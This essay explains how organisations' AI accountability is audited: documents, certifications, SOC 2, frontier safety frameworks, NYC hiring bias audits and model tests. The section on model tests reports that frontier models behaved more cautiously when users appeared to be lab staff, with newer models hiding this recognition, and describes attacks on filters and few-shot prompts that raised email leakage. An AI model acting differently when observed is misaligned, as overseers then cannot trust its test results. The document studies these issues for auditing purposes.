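# Auditing how organisations govern AI: documents, model tests, decision records, escalations and outcomes

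## What does it mean to audit an organisation's accountability for AI?

An AI accountability audit is an independent examination of whether an organisation answers for the artificial intelligence it builds or uses. The organisation may be a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, an employer that screens job candidates, a public agency that allots care, or a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Governments increasingly ask for audits. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) cites New York City, which requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act, which provides for conformity assessments of high-risk systems. Rules like these direct auditors mostly to software and paperwork. An organisation can have both in good order and still release a system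 over the objections of the staff whose job is to stop it. To find that out, auditors also need evidence of how people behaved.

### Accountability as a relation

People often use "accountable" as praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this sense accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which somebody can hold an actor to account. Auditors need the second sense, because the first covers openness, fairness, responsiveness and much else, with no agreed standard for any of it.

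*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union by the Dutch public administration scholar Bovens, sets out how accountability works. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a body that Bovens calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. For a company's AI, it might be the board or a regulator.

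The definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. Publishing information does not qualify, because no particular body has to examine it. Consulting the public before a decision does not qualify either, because accountability in this sense looks back at conduct. Consequences must be possible, but they can be informal, and the forum need not actually impose them. Bovens preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" partly because ombudsmen often secure redress without any power to punish. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the requirement to AI: "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, add that the actor must recognise the forum's authority. Kun doubts that powerful AI companies will do so unprompted. Makers of network equipment submit to compatibility tests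 because nobody would buy a Wi-Fi hotspot that works with only some devices, but Kun thinks neither markets nor laws yet put as much pressure on AI companies.

Auditors are usually outside this relation. Bovens observed that many chambers of audit can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) similarly describes AI audits as producing information that forums must then work to understand, use and apply. A board can read a damning report and take no action, leaving the company as unaccountable as before. New York's hiring audits are somewhat similar. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), they established that employers had complied with a procedure, but they left remedies to other mechanisms.

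Informing and judging partly overlap. Kun describes accountability as a chain that runs from a request for explanation through response, debate, judgement and sanction to changes in the AI system. Gathering audit evidence belongs to the request and response stages, but Kun places publication of the results at the sanction stage, and Bovens also counts bad publicity among the informal consequences. An auditor who may publish therefore has a little of a forum's power, while one who reports only to the managers under examination has none and depends on them to act.

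### The parts of an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. ERA's *Audit*, a reference page of the EU's rail agency, reproduces this definition. The definition includes criteria, evidence and independence, and an audit also has a fourth part, the conclusion that the auditor reports.

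Audit criteria are the benchmarks an auditor uses to judge an organisation. They can come from law, a published standard or the organisation's own promises, and a badly chosen one can spoil an otherwise careful audit. Ragnedda and Ruiu give the example of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care by predicting their future costs. Because less money had historically been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to ask who chose the objective, who controls the system, who gains from it, who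 bears its errors and who can contest a decision.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for assurance work outside financial statements, distinguishes the quantity of evidence (sufficiency) from its quality (appropriateness). A thousand signed approval forms are plenty of evidence, but the quality is poor if people signed them after the fact.

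Under ISO's definition, auditors are independent if they are not responsible for what they audit, so an organisation's own internal audit department can qualify. Outsiders tend not to trust internal audits, which *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) attributes partly to organisations rarely sharing the findings externally. Diakopoulos would call a product team's check of its own product an evaluation rather than an audit.

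### How much confidence a conclusion carries

Assurance is the confidence that an audit's conclusion gives its readers. The IAASB defines two levels of assurance by the risk that the auditor reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. The auditor then states an opinion, for example that the company followed its release procedure, in all material respects, from January to December. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The conclusion then takes a negative form, for example that, based on the work done, nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the company departed from its procedure.

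A hurried reader can easily miss the difference between the two sentences, which is that the negative form allows for departures the auditor's narrower checks were unlikely to catch. The IAASB requires even limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential". If an auditor cannot reach that level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, the auditor must either resign or decline to give a conclusion.

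The auditor's access largely determines which grade of assurance is possible. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that below some threshold of access, an auditor can give only limited assurance, however skilled they are. Who makes the assessment also matters. In what IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the organisation or another party assesses the matter against the criteria and the auditor checks that assessment. In a direct engagement, the auditor makes the assessment. For frontier AI developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

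### Model, system and governance

AI auditors can examine three things, which Gomez and colleagues treat as layers. A model-level audit examines how a model behaves and what it can do, such as whether it has dangerous capabilities or whether its filters withstand attacks. A system-level audit covers what surrounds the model, including access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response and the protection of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions about AI systems, what information they use, and who can overrule them. Diakopoulos, who draws a similar three-way division, thinks governance audits may borrow methods from journalism and ethnography because they have to reconstruct who knew what, and when.

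Gomez and colleagues rate model-level audits as the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, since attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. They rate governance-level audits as the cheapest and most durable, arguing that decision rights and oversight structures seldom change. They based these ratings on reasoning about the work involved, not on measured costs. The claim about durability also fits the structures better than how people behave within them, since a committee's terms of reference may last for years while its members stop reading the papers in a busy month.

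Good findings at one layer do not show that the others are sound. Before its 2017 breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it left known software vulnerabilities unpatched and intruders exploited them. Good technical results can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for cases where an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company. For example, the company may tightly control its flagship product while an internal tool with broader permissions goes unexamined, or engineers may loosen a filter the week after the test. Brundage and colleagues also see reason to examine governance even when the main worry is technical, because an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and under what incentives, can judge how far to believe it.

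### Five kinds of evidence

An auditor can draw on five kinds of evidence across these objects. Documents are policies, procedures, organisation charts and certificates. Model tests measure a model's behaviour or capabilities. Decision records are made at the time of a decision and show what was known, who decided, and why. Escalation means passing a warning or disagreement to someone with the authority to act on it, and an escalation record shows who raised the concern, when, who received it and what they decided. Outcome evidence is what happened afterwards, including incidents, complaints, harms, reversals, repairs, recurrences and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

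In practice, they differ in whether they bear on a control's design or its operation. A control is a rule or step meant to prevent, detect or correct a problem. Financial auditors examine both. The American accountants' institute (AICPA, 2019) defines an audit of internal control over financial reporting as covering "design and operating effectiveness", and PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for listed companies, has auditors test the two separately. Design effectiveness is whether the control would do its job if people followed it, and operating effectiveness is whether they did follow it consistently over a period.

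Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that answers questions about drug doses. Under company policy, the safety lead must approve each new version before it goes to customers.

The design could fail in several ways even if everyone follows the rule. The safety lead might receive the test results only after signing. The head of product might be able to reverse a refusal without giving a reason. The definition of "new version" might include a new model but not a loosened filter. If the design is sound, the auditor checks how the rule operated in practice, starting with a list of the year's releases. The auditor takes this list from the deployment log rather than the folder of signed forms, because a release that nobody approved would have no form. In this example, the log lists 24 releases.

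The company's documents would show that the rule exists, whom it binds and whether the safety lead has the power to refuse. An auditor could use them to assess the rule's design, but not to determine what happened with any of the 24 releases.

A model test might show that the May version of the assistant gives wrong doses for children, but that alone doesn't show whether the organisation followed its sign-off rule. A safe version can be released without sign-off, and a safety lead can approve a faulty one in good faith after a test that missed the fault. The test result becomes evidence about the rule when records show who received it and when, for example that the safety lead had the failing score on Monday and signed off on Tuesday.

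Decision records would supply those dates. They might show that the sign-off came before the release in 20 cases and after it in four, all four in the last week of a quarter. That would be evidence of how the sign-off operates in practice, and the timing would suggest a cause for the late ones. Gomez and colleagues name deployment without a required safety sign-off as the kind of event that should trigger an unscheduled audit.

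The auditor might learn from the escalation records that a tester warned the safety lead about children's doses in April, that the safety lead asked the head of product for a delay, and that the head of product rejected the request within the hour. The auditor would then read the signature on the May form differently, because the procedure was followed but the person with the power to refuse could not use it.

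The auditor also examines outcomes. Suppose hospitals complain in June, the company withdraws the version, and in September the same fault comes back in another release, again with a signed approval. This suggests that nobody changed how the company approves releases after the first failure. If there had been no complaints, the auditor could have concluded much less, because good luck or poor reporting can also explain a year without complaints.

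### What should count for most

People who work on AI audits disagree about how to weigh these kinds of evidence. Those who favour documents and tests value results that others can check and compare. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated, transparent and reproducible wherever feasible, so that auditors apply them consistently across companies. A second auditor can rerun a test, unlike an interview. Documents are also cheap to examine and carry little security risk, and Gomez and colleagues call charts, policies and similar documents the clearest case for unrestricted access. Testing frontier models is not cheap, although developers who already commission outside tests have much of the necessary infrastructure. Tests can also lead to repairs. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found safety issues in models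 before release, and that the developers then addressed them.

Some evidence also arrives too late to warn of new problems. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Krywko asked Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the AI research nonprofit Transluce, about sampling a model's real conversations. "It doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen," Steinhardt replied. The objection applies more strongly to complaints and incidents, which arrive after somebody has been harmed.

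The opposing view is that only conduct over time shows whether an organisation is accountable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none: "These auditors need access to people, primarily." Gomez and colleagues cite audits connected with the Boeing 737 MAX, which found that procedures were documented but systematically not followed. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on audit experience, claims that AI systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before deployment, not because bias is unsolvable. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) goes further, arguing that an organisation can remain formally responsible for an AI system while lacking the operational authority to govern it, in which case its committees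 and policies will look complete but control very little. These last two claims rest on experience and theory, not on a count of cases.

Evidence of conduct, such as interviews and internal messages, is sensitive and hard to compare between companies. Auditors who get close enough to see how people behave can also compromise their independence. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors alongside a developer's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

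The disagreement is partly about which question the audit should answer. A hospital deciding whether to switch on the assistant next week needs to know how it handles children's doses, and a test is the best evidence it can get in time. But to decide whether to trust the company's sign-off rule, a regulator needs to know what happened when a test went badly or somebody objected. Bovens defines accountability in terms of past conduct, so the regulator's question is the one about accountability, and for that question the case for examining conduct is stronger. Such evidence exists only if there have been bad test results or objections, however. If a young company has made three releases with no failed test and no objection from staff, an auditor cannot tell from its records whether the safety lead could have stopped a fourth.

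## What can policies, certificates and other documents prove?

Auditors usually read an organisation's documents first, because they already exist. A dated document is strong evidence that, by that date, the organisation had made a rule, named somebody to apply it or promised something. It is much weaker evidence of what staff did next.

### What each document establishes

An AI policy sets rules and assigns responsibilities. One example is the sign-off rule at the company that sells the drug-dose assistant to hospitals. Training records might show that product managers read the policy, but not that any of them ever waited for an approval.

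A risk register lists the risks an organisation has identified, usually with a rating, an owner and a planned response for each. Auditors value it mainly as evidence of what the organisation knew. If the company entered "wrong doses for children" in February, its managers can't claim in June that nobody foresaw the hospitals' complaints. The entry doesn't show that its owner acted on the risk. Equifax, for example, kept such registers before its breach. Old versions of a register can be more useful than the current one, because they can show that somebody lowered a rating a week before a release without adding a safeguard.

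Before an organisation starts using a system, an impact assessment predicts whom it could harm and how badly. The assessment proves which groups and harms the organisation considered, but its predictions may be wrong, and one finished after the launch can't have influenced the decision to launch. Many organisations also document their AI poorly. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documentation as optional because they work fast and on several projects at once, and that the requirements are vaguer and less strictly enforced than in healthcare. A missing assessment may therefore reflect haste rather than concealment. Verma and colleagues also quote Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, who described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable"; an organisation may have completed an assessment partly because it expected an audit.

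A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits, and a system card also covers the filters and other safeguards around the model. The cards show what the developer claims to have tested and found, but the developer usually chose the tests and decided what to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), almost no leading AI company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

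Frontier AI developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Companies began publishing these in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and sixteen agreed to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later, and twelve have published one. For an audit of governance, the most useful passages cover who decides on a release and who can overrule them. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets extract these from five companies' frameworks:

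| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule or must agree | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, with a Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role | About once a year, on whether the company followed its main procedures |
| OpenAI | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse the decision | Security audits |
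| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | No board committee named | None described |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | The board oversees compliance, but its power over releases is unspecified | None described |
| xAI | Not specified | Nobody named | None described |

An outsider can learn from this that OpenAI's leadership is allowed to reject its safety advisers' recommendation, but not whether it ever has. If a company's documents don't name the person who decides, an auditor can also report that gap as a weakness in the design without examining any releases.

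### How ISO/IEC 42001 certification works

Two international standards bodies, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it builds or uses. An organisation can ask an outside certifier to confirm that it meets the standard.

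The organisation first defines the scope of its management system, meaning the part of its business and the AI systems that it will cover. The drug-dose company could include its hospital assistant and leave out a tool that only its engineers use. The certificate would then not cover the engineers' tool, however risky it was, so a reader should check the scope first.

Next, the organisation assesses its risks and chooses controls. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives, as the consultancy Elevate Consult notes. The organisation records which controls it has adopted, and why it has left out the others, in a document called the Statement of Applicability. The certifier later audits the organisation against this statement.

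The organisation then hires a certifier, which normally makes two visits. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's note for its clients, describes Stage 1 as a document review and planning visit and Stage 2 as the initial audit. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditors look at how the system operates at Stage 2, so a certificate is based on more than documents. If they find departures from the standard, the organisation has to deal with them before it receives the certificate.

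The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years the certifier returns for surveillance audits, which Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* describes as abbreviated reviews. They concentrate on the parts of the standard about operation, performance and improvement, and cover only a sample of the annex's controls. A full recertification audit follows.

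Checking only a sample of records saves time but can miss problems. In the earlier example, the safety lead signed four of the year's 24 releases late. If an auditor picks five releases at random, the chance of missing all four late ones is C(20,5)/C(24,5), or about 36 percent. The chance would be higher if the company's staff chose the five.

The certifier's own standards also matter. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements for certifiers to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2025). The final draft bars certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on risk management or on management systems for AI, information security or data protection (ISO/IEC, 2025). Certifiers also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". They may teach public courses if the material is generic. The audit team must know about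 AI methods, the relevant law and the client's industry, though no single member has to know all of it.

These rules stop certifiers from assessing their own advice, but the client still chooses and pays the certifier. The rules also work only if someone enforces them. National accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to check certifiers, but a company can also buy a certificate from an unaccredited certifier, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports widespread confusion about the difference.

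An accredited certificate is decent evidence that, within the stated scope, an organisation had a working management system when the auditors visited. It does not show that any particular model is safe, or that certified organisations behave better than others. Most research on the second question covers older standards.

### A date or a period: SOC 2 reports

Many software companies show their customers a SOC 2 report instead of, or as well as, a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 for companies that run services for others. An accountant examines the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria don't cover whether an AI system gives safe or fair answers.

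In a Type I report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date. A Type II report adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results.

Suppose the drug-dose company had included its sign-off rule in a SOC 2 examination. A Type I report dated 15 February could be entirely favourable, because the rule was sound and in force that day. For a Type II report covering the whole year, the accountant would have to test a sample of releases. If the sample included one of the late approvals, the accountant would list it as an exception, and customers could read about it even if the overall opinion was favourable. Readers of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate don't get this detail, because the certifier gives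 its audit report to the client.

Even a Type II report says little about whether a control would hold under pressure, if nobody challenged it during the period.

### What reviewers can find in published documents

Outsiders can still compare what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, covered more kinds of document in its July 2026 review.

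The institute's staff collected evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. They used public material, including system cards, frameworks, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades.

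No company did well. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers' finding that drew most attention, reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds.

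Anthropic once committed to pausing unilaterally, but under its newer policy it will consider a pause depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks from other developers' models. If it does, it must acknowledge the change publicly, show that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and keep its safeguards more protective than those of the other developers. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments.

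Documents support this kind of conclusion well, because anyone can compare two versions of a framework. But the comparison shows what the four companies promised, not whether any of them reached a threshold and carried on regardless. To find that out, an auditor would have to judge each decision against the version in force that day, and so would need every version with its dates. An amendment would deserve particular attention if it was made shortly before a release that the old wording would have blocked.

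The institute acknowledges that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. Companies rarely disclose how they protect model weights, so the reviewers could not assess that. They also had difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that publishes little, and the institute concedes that its method may undervalue safety culture. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against superintelligence that the institute organised.

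The review also compares policies with conduct in one area, whistleblowing. Reviewers gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that restricts what a former employee may say about it. They could make that comparison only because the dispute had become public. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, they had neither a published policy nor any reports of retaliation. Some reviewers saw little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the lack of reported incidents.

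### Why paper and practice part ways

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because funders, customers and regulators expect them. A company with a risk committee looks responsible, which brings in contracts and investment whether or not the committee improves any decision. Eventually the committee gets in the way of daily work, perhaps by holding up a sale. Abolishing it would damage trust in the company and obeying it would delay work, so managers keep the committee and let staff work around it.

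Meyer and Rowan called this separation decoupling. It can happen without anybody lying, because people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith and the organisation avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap. If Meyer and Rowan are right, an audit confined to documents is the easiest kind for a decoupled organisation to pass.

Lauren Edelman, a scholar of law and society, studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear what an employer had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman argued that employers set up anti-discrimination offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which demonstrated attention to the law while letting managers keep much of their old discretion. Edelman called such structures symbolic, though some did change how employers behaved. Edelman and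 colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers' own policies and procedures began to shape what the law required of them.

AI regulators will repeat the judges' mistake if they check only that a company's safety framework exists and covers the required topics. Stelling and colleagues observe that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, and the companies write the frameworks themselves.

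The weakened pause pledges don't fit decoupling very well, because a decoupled company would have kept its pledge and ignored it. These companies rewrote theirs in public and took the criticism. A July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, recounted in the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, came closer. They argued that voluntary frameworks "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. They were only partly right, since the four companies kept their frameworks and weakened particular commitments.

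### The case for written criteria

Auditors still need documents, because a written rule establishes what the organisation required. Without one, an auditor who finds a release without sign-off can't show that it broke a rule, and the manager can answer that nobody said a signature was necessary. The drug-dose company had a written rule, so each of its four late signatures was a breach.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. A developer that departs from its framework may therefore be breaking the law. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law.

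How much an auditor can prove depends on how precisely the company wrote its rules. Meta's framework bases its risk rating for cyberattacks partly on scores from specified tests, so an auditor with the scores could check the rating. For chemical and biological risks, Meta discloses no such threshold, so an outside auditor would have to rely almost entirely on the company's own judgement. The Future of Life Institute found that companies rarely set quantitative thresholds. A legal duty to comply may discourage them from doing so, since a vague commitment is harder to break. California's law requires developers to describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk but lets them choose the thresholds.

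## What can tests of the model prove?

An auditor who tests a model can see how it behaves without relying on the developer's description of it. The two main kinds of model-level audit are bias audits and tests of capabilities and safeguards. A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people, such as men and women applying for the same job. Capability and safeguard tests examine whether a model can do something dangerous, and whether its refusals and filters hold when someone tries to make it do so. Both kinds can give strong evidence about a model but show little about the organisation behind it.

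### How a bias audit works

The usual measure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a screening tool puts forward 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. American enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb, and the ratio alone can't prove or rule out illegal discrimination.

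Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains that the auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median under New York City's rules. That comparison can be a poor guide to how an employer uses the scores. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, the impact ratio could be 1, meaning that men and women were equally likely to score above the median, while nearly everyone interviewed was a man.

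Missing data causes more trouble, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose 25 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 30/125 and the impact ratio would fall to 0.48. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 55/125 and the ratio would rise to 0.88. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for audits published in New York and found that 70 percent of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. They concede that the applicants with missing data are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28 percent.

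### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate the impact ratios every year. The employer must also post a summary on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost $500 to $1,500 a day. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other discrimination laws still apply.

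Employers largely decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers had complied. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers as if they were looking for a job. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its pages on two job sites. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional work.

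After checking the students' finds and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The researchers couldn't conclude that the other 253 were breaking the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that complied but not those that didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

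In the audits that employers posted, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on sale, and possibly most, violate that rule. Several also had clients that paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues point out that a lawyer might well advise against posting, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant to sue, and the lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines.

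Gerchick and colleagues later gathered all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53 percent, so this result is closer to the earlier one than it looks. It also shows that employers and vendors sometimes publish unflattering figures. Selective publication is probably real, given what the auditors said, but nobody knows how common it is.

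The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a note by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the findings. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The agency had a workbook for these reviews but had not used it. The auditors also made test calls about automated hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

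The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In November 2026 another law firm, WilmerHale, told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the agency generally, under a new commissioner with more money and staff.

### Why a valid bias test says little about the employer

If an employer posts an audit in which every calculation is right and every ratio is above 0.8, a reader learns that the tool treated the groups fairly evenly in the data the auditor used. That data may not have come from the employer. The city lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the posting employer's own data an audit contained. When there are too few real records, auditors may use test data. Some used randomly generated scores for applicants, and ratios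 calculated from those scores have no bearing on anyone's hiring.

Even good data may cover only part of the hiring process. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision that the tool feeds into. An audit of the tool alone would miss a manager who ignores its recommendations whenever they favour older women.

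The employer's choice about publication matters most for accountability. Ten employers might commission audits, with four keeping bad results private and six posting good ones. All six posted audits could be valid, but a reader who concluded from them that the city's hiring tools were fair would be wrong. To judge any one of the ten employers, an auditor would need a list of the tools it uses, every bias audit it paid for, and a record of who decided what to publish. The Comptroller's staff examined the city agency in roughly this way, by repeating its reviews and calling its hotline.

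### What a pass and a fail prove about danger

Capability and safeguard tests can prove that a risk exists, but they can't rule one out. If a model completes a cyberattack in a realistic test, the auditor knows that it can. A failed attempt shows only that these testers didn't get it to succeed with the prompts, tools and time they had, and more skilled testers might. Similarly, one successful attack proves that a filter can fail, but a filter that has withstood a hundred attacks could still fail against another.

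A failed test also doesn't show how much harm will follow. A filter may fail only against an attack that few people could carry out, or the model may reveal information that is already in any library. The auditor has to judge severity separately.

Repeating a test gives stronger evidence, but even hundreds of repetitions can miss a success rate that matters at scale. Suppose testers draw 300 attacks at random from a population of attacks and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate there is about a 5 percent chance of seeing no success in 300 tries (0.99^300 is about 0.05). If a public service received 100,000 such attacks a month, about 1,000 could get through. The calculation also covers only the population of attacks that the testers sampled, and real attackers look for new ones.

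The conditions chosen for a test can determine whether a model passes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* gives an example based on published results for GPT-4-0314, an early version of OpenAI's model. The researchers placed email addresses in the text given to the model and measured how often it revealed them. It revealed none when the text contained no examples of addresses being disclosed. It revealed them in 51 percent of trials after one example and in 84 percent after three. An auditor who ran only the first test would have passed the model. The average of the three results, 45 percent, does not describe any of them, so Eticas bases its grade on the worst result and also records whether the problem appeared in more than one test.

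Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In August 2026 Steinhardt's group, Transluce, reported that frontier models changed their behaviour depending on who they seemed to be talking to, even when the task was the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Steinhardt told Krywko that this recognition is no longer visible in newer models, which makes the behaviour harder to spot. If a tester resembles a lab employee, the model may seem more careful in the test than it is with other people.

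### The double-blind test of Gemini

A developer can also spoil a test by seeing the questions in advance. This can happen by accident, when test questions end up in the model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of 31 models. Evaluators who test a proprietary model over the internet also have to send their questions to the developer's computers. They could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but developers rarely share the weights, which are valuable and dangerous to lose.

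In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way round this, which Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) describe in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Its main partner was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a computer whose hardware encrypts everything in its memory so that even the company running it shouldn't be able to read the contents.

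Before uploading anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software on the enclave to confirm it is the software they agreed on. The developer then loads the model and the evaluator loads the questions. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results. OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the software for the exchange, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that AVERI could not see Gemini's weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the British government's AI institute had used only public material, so neither side had a secret to protect.

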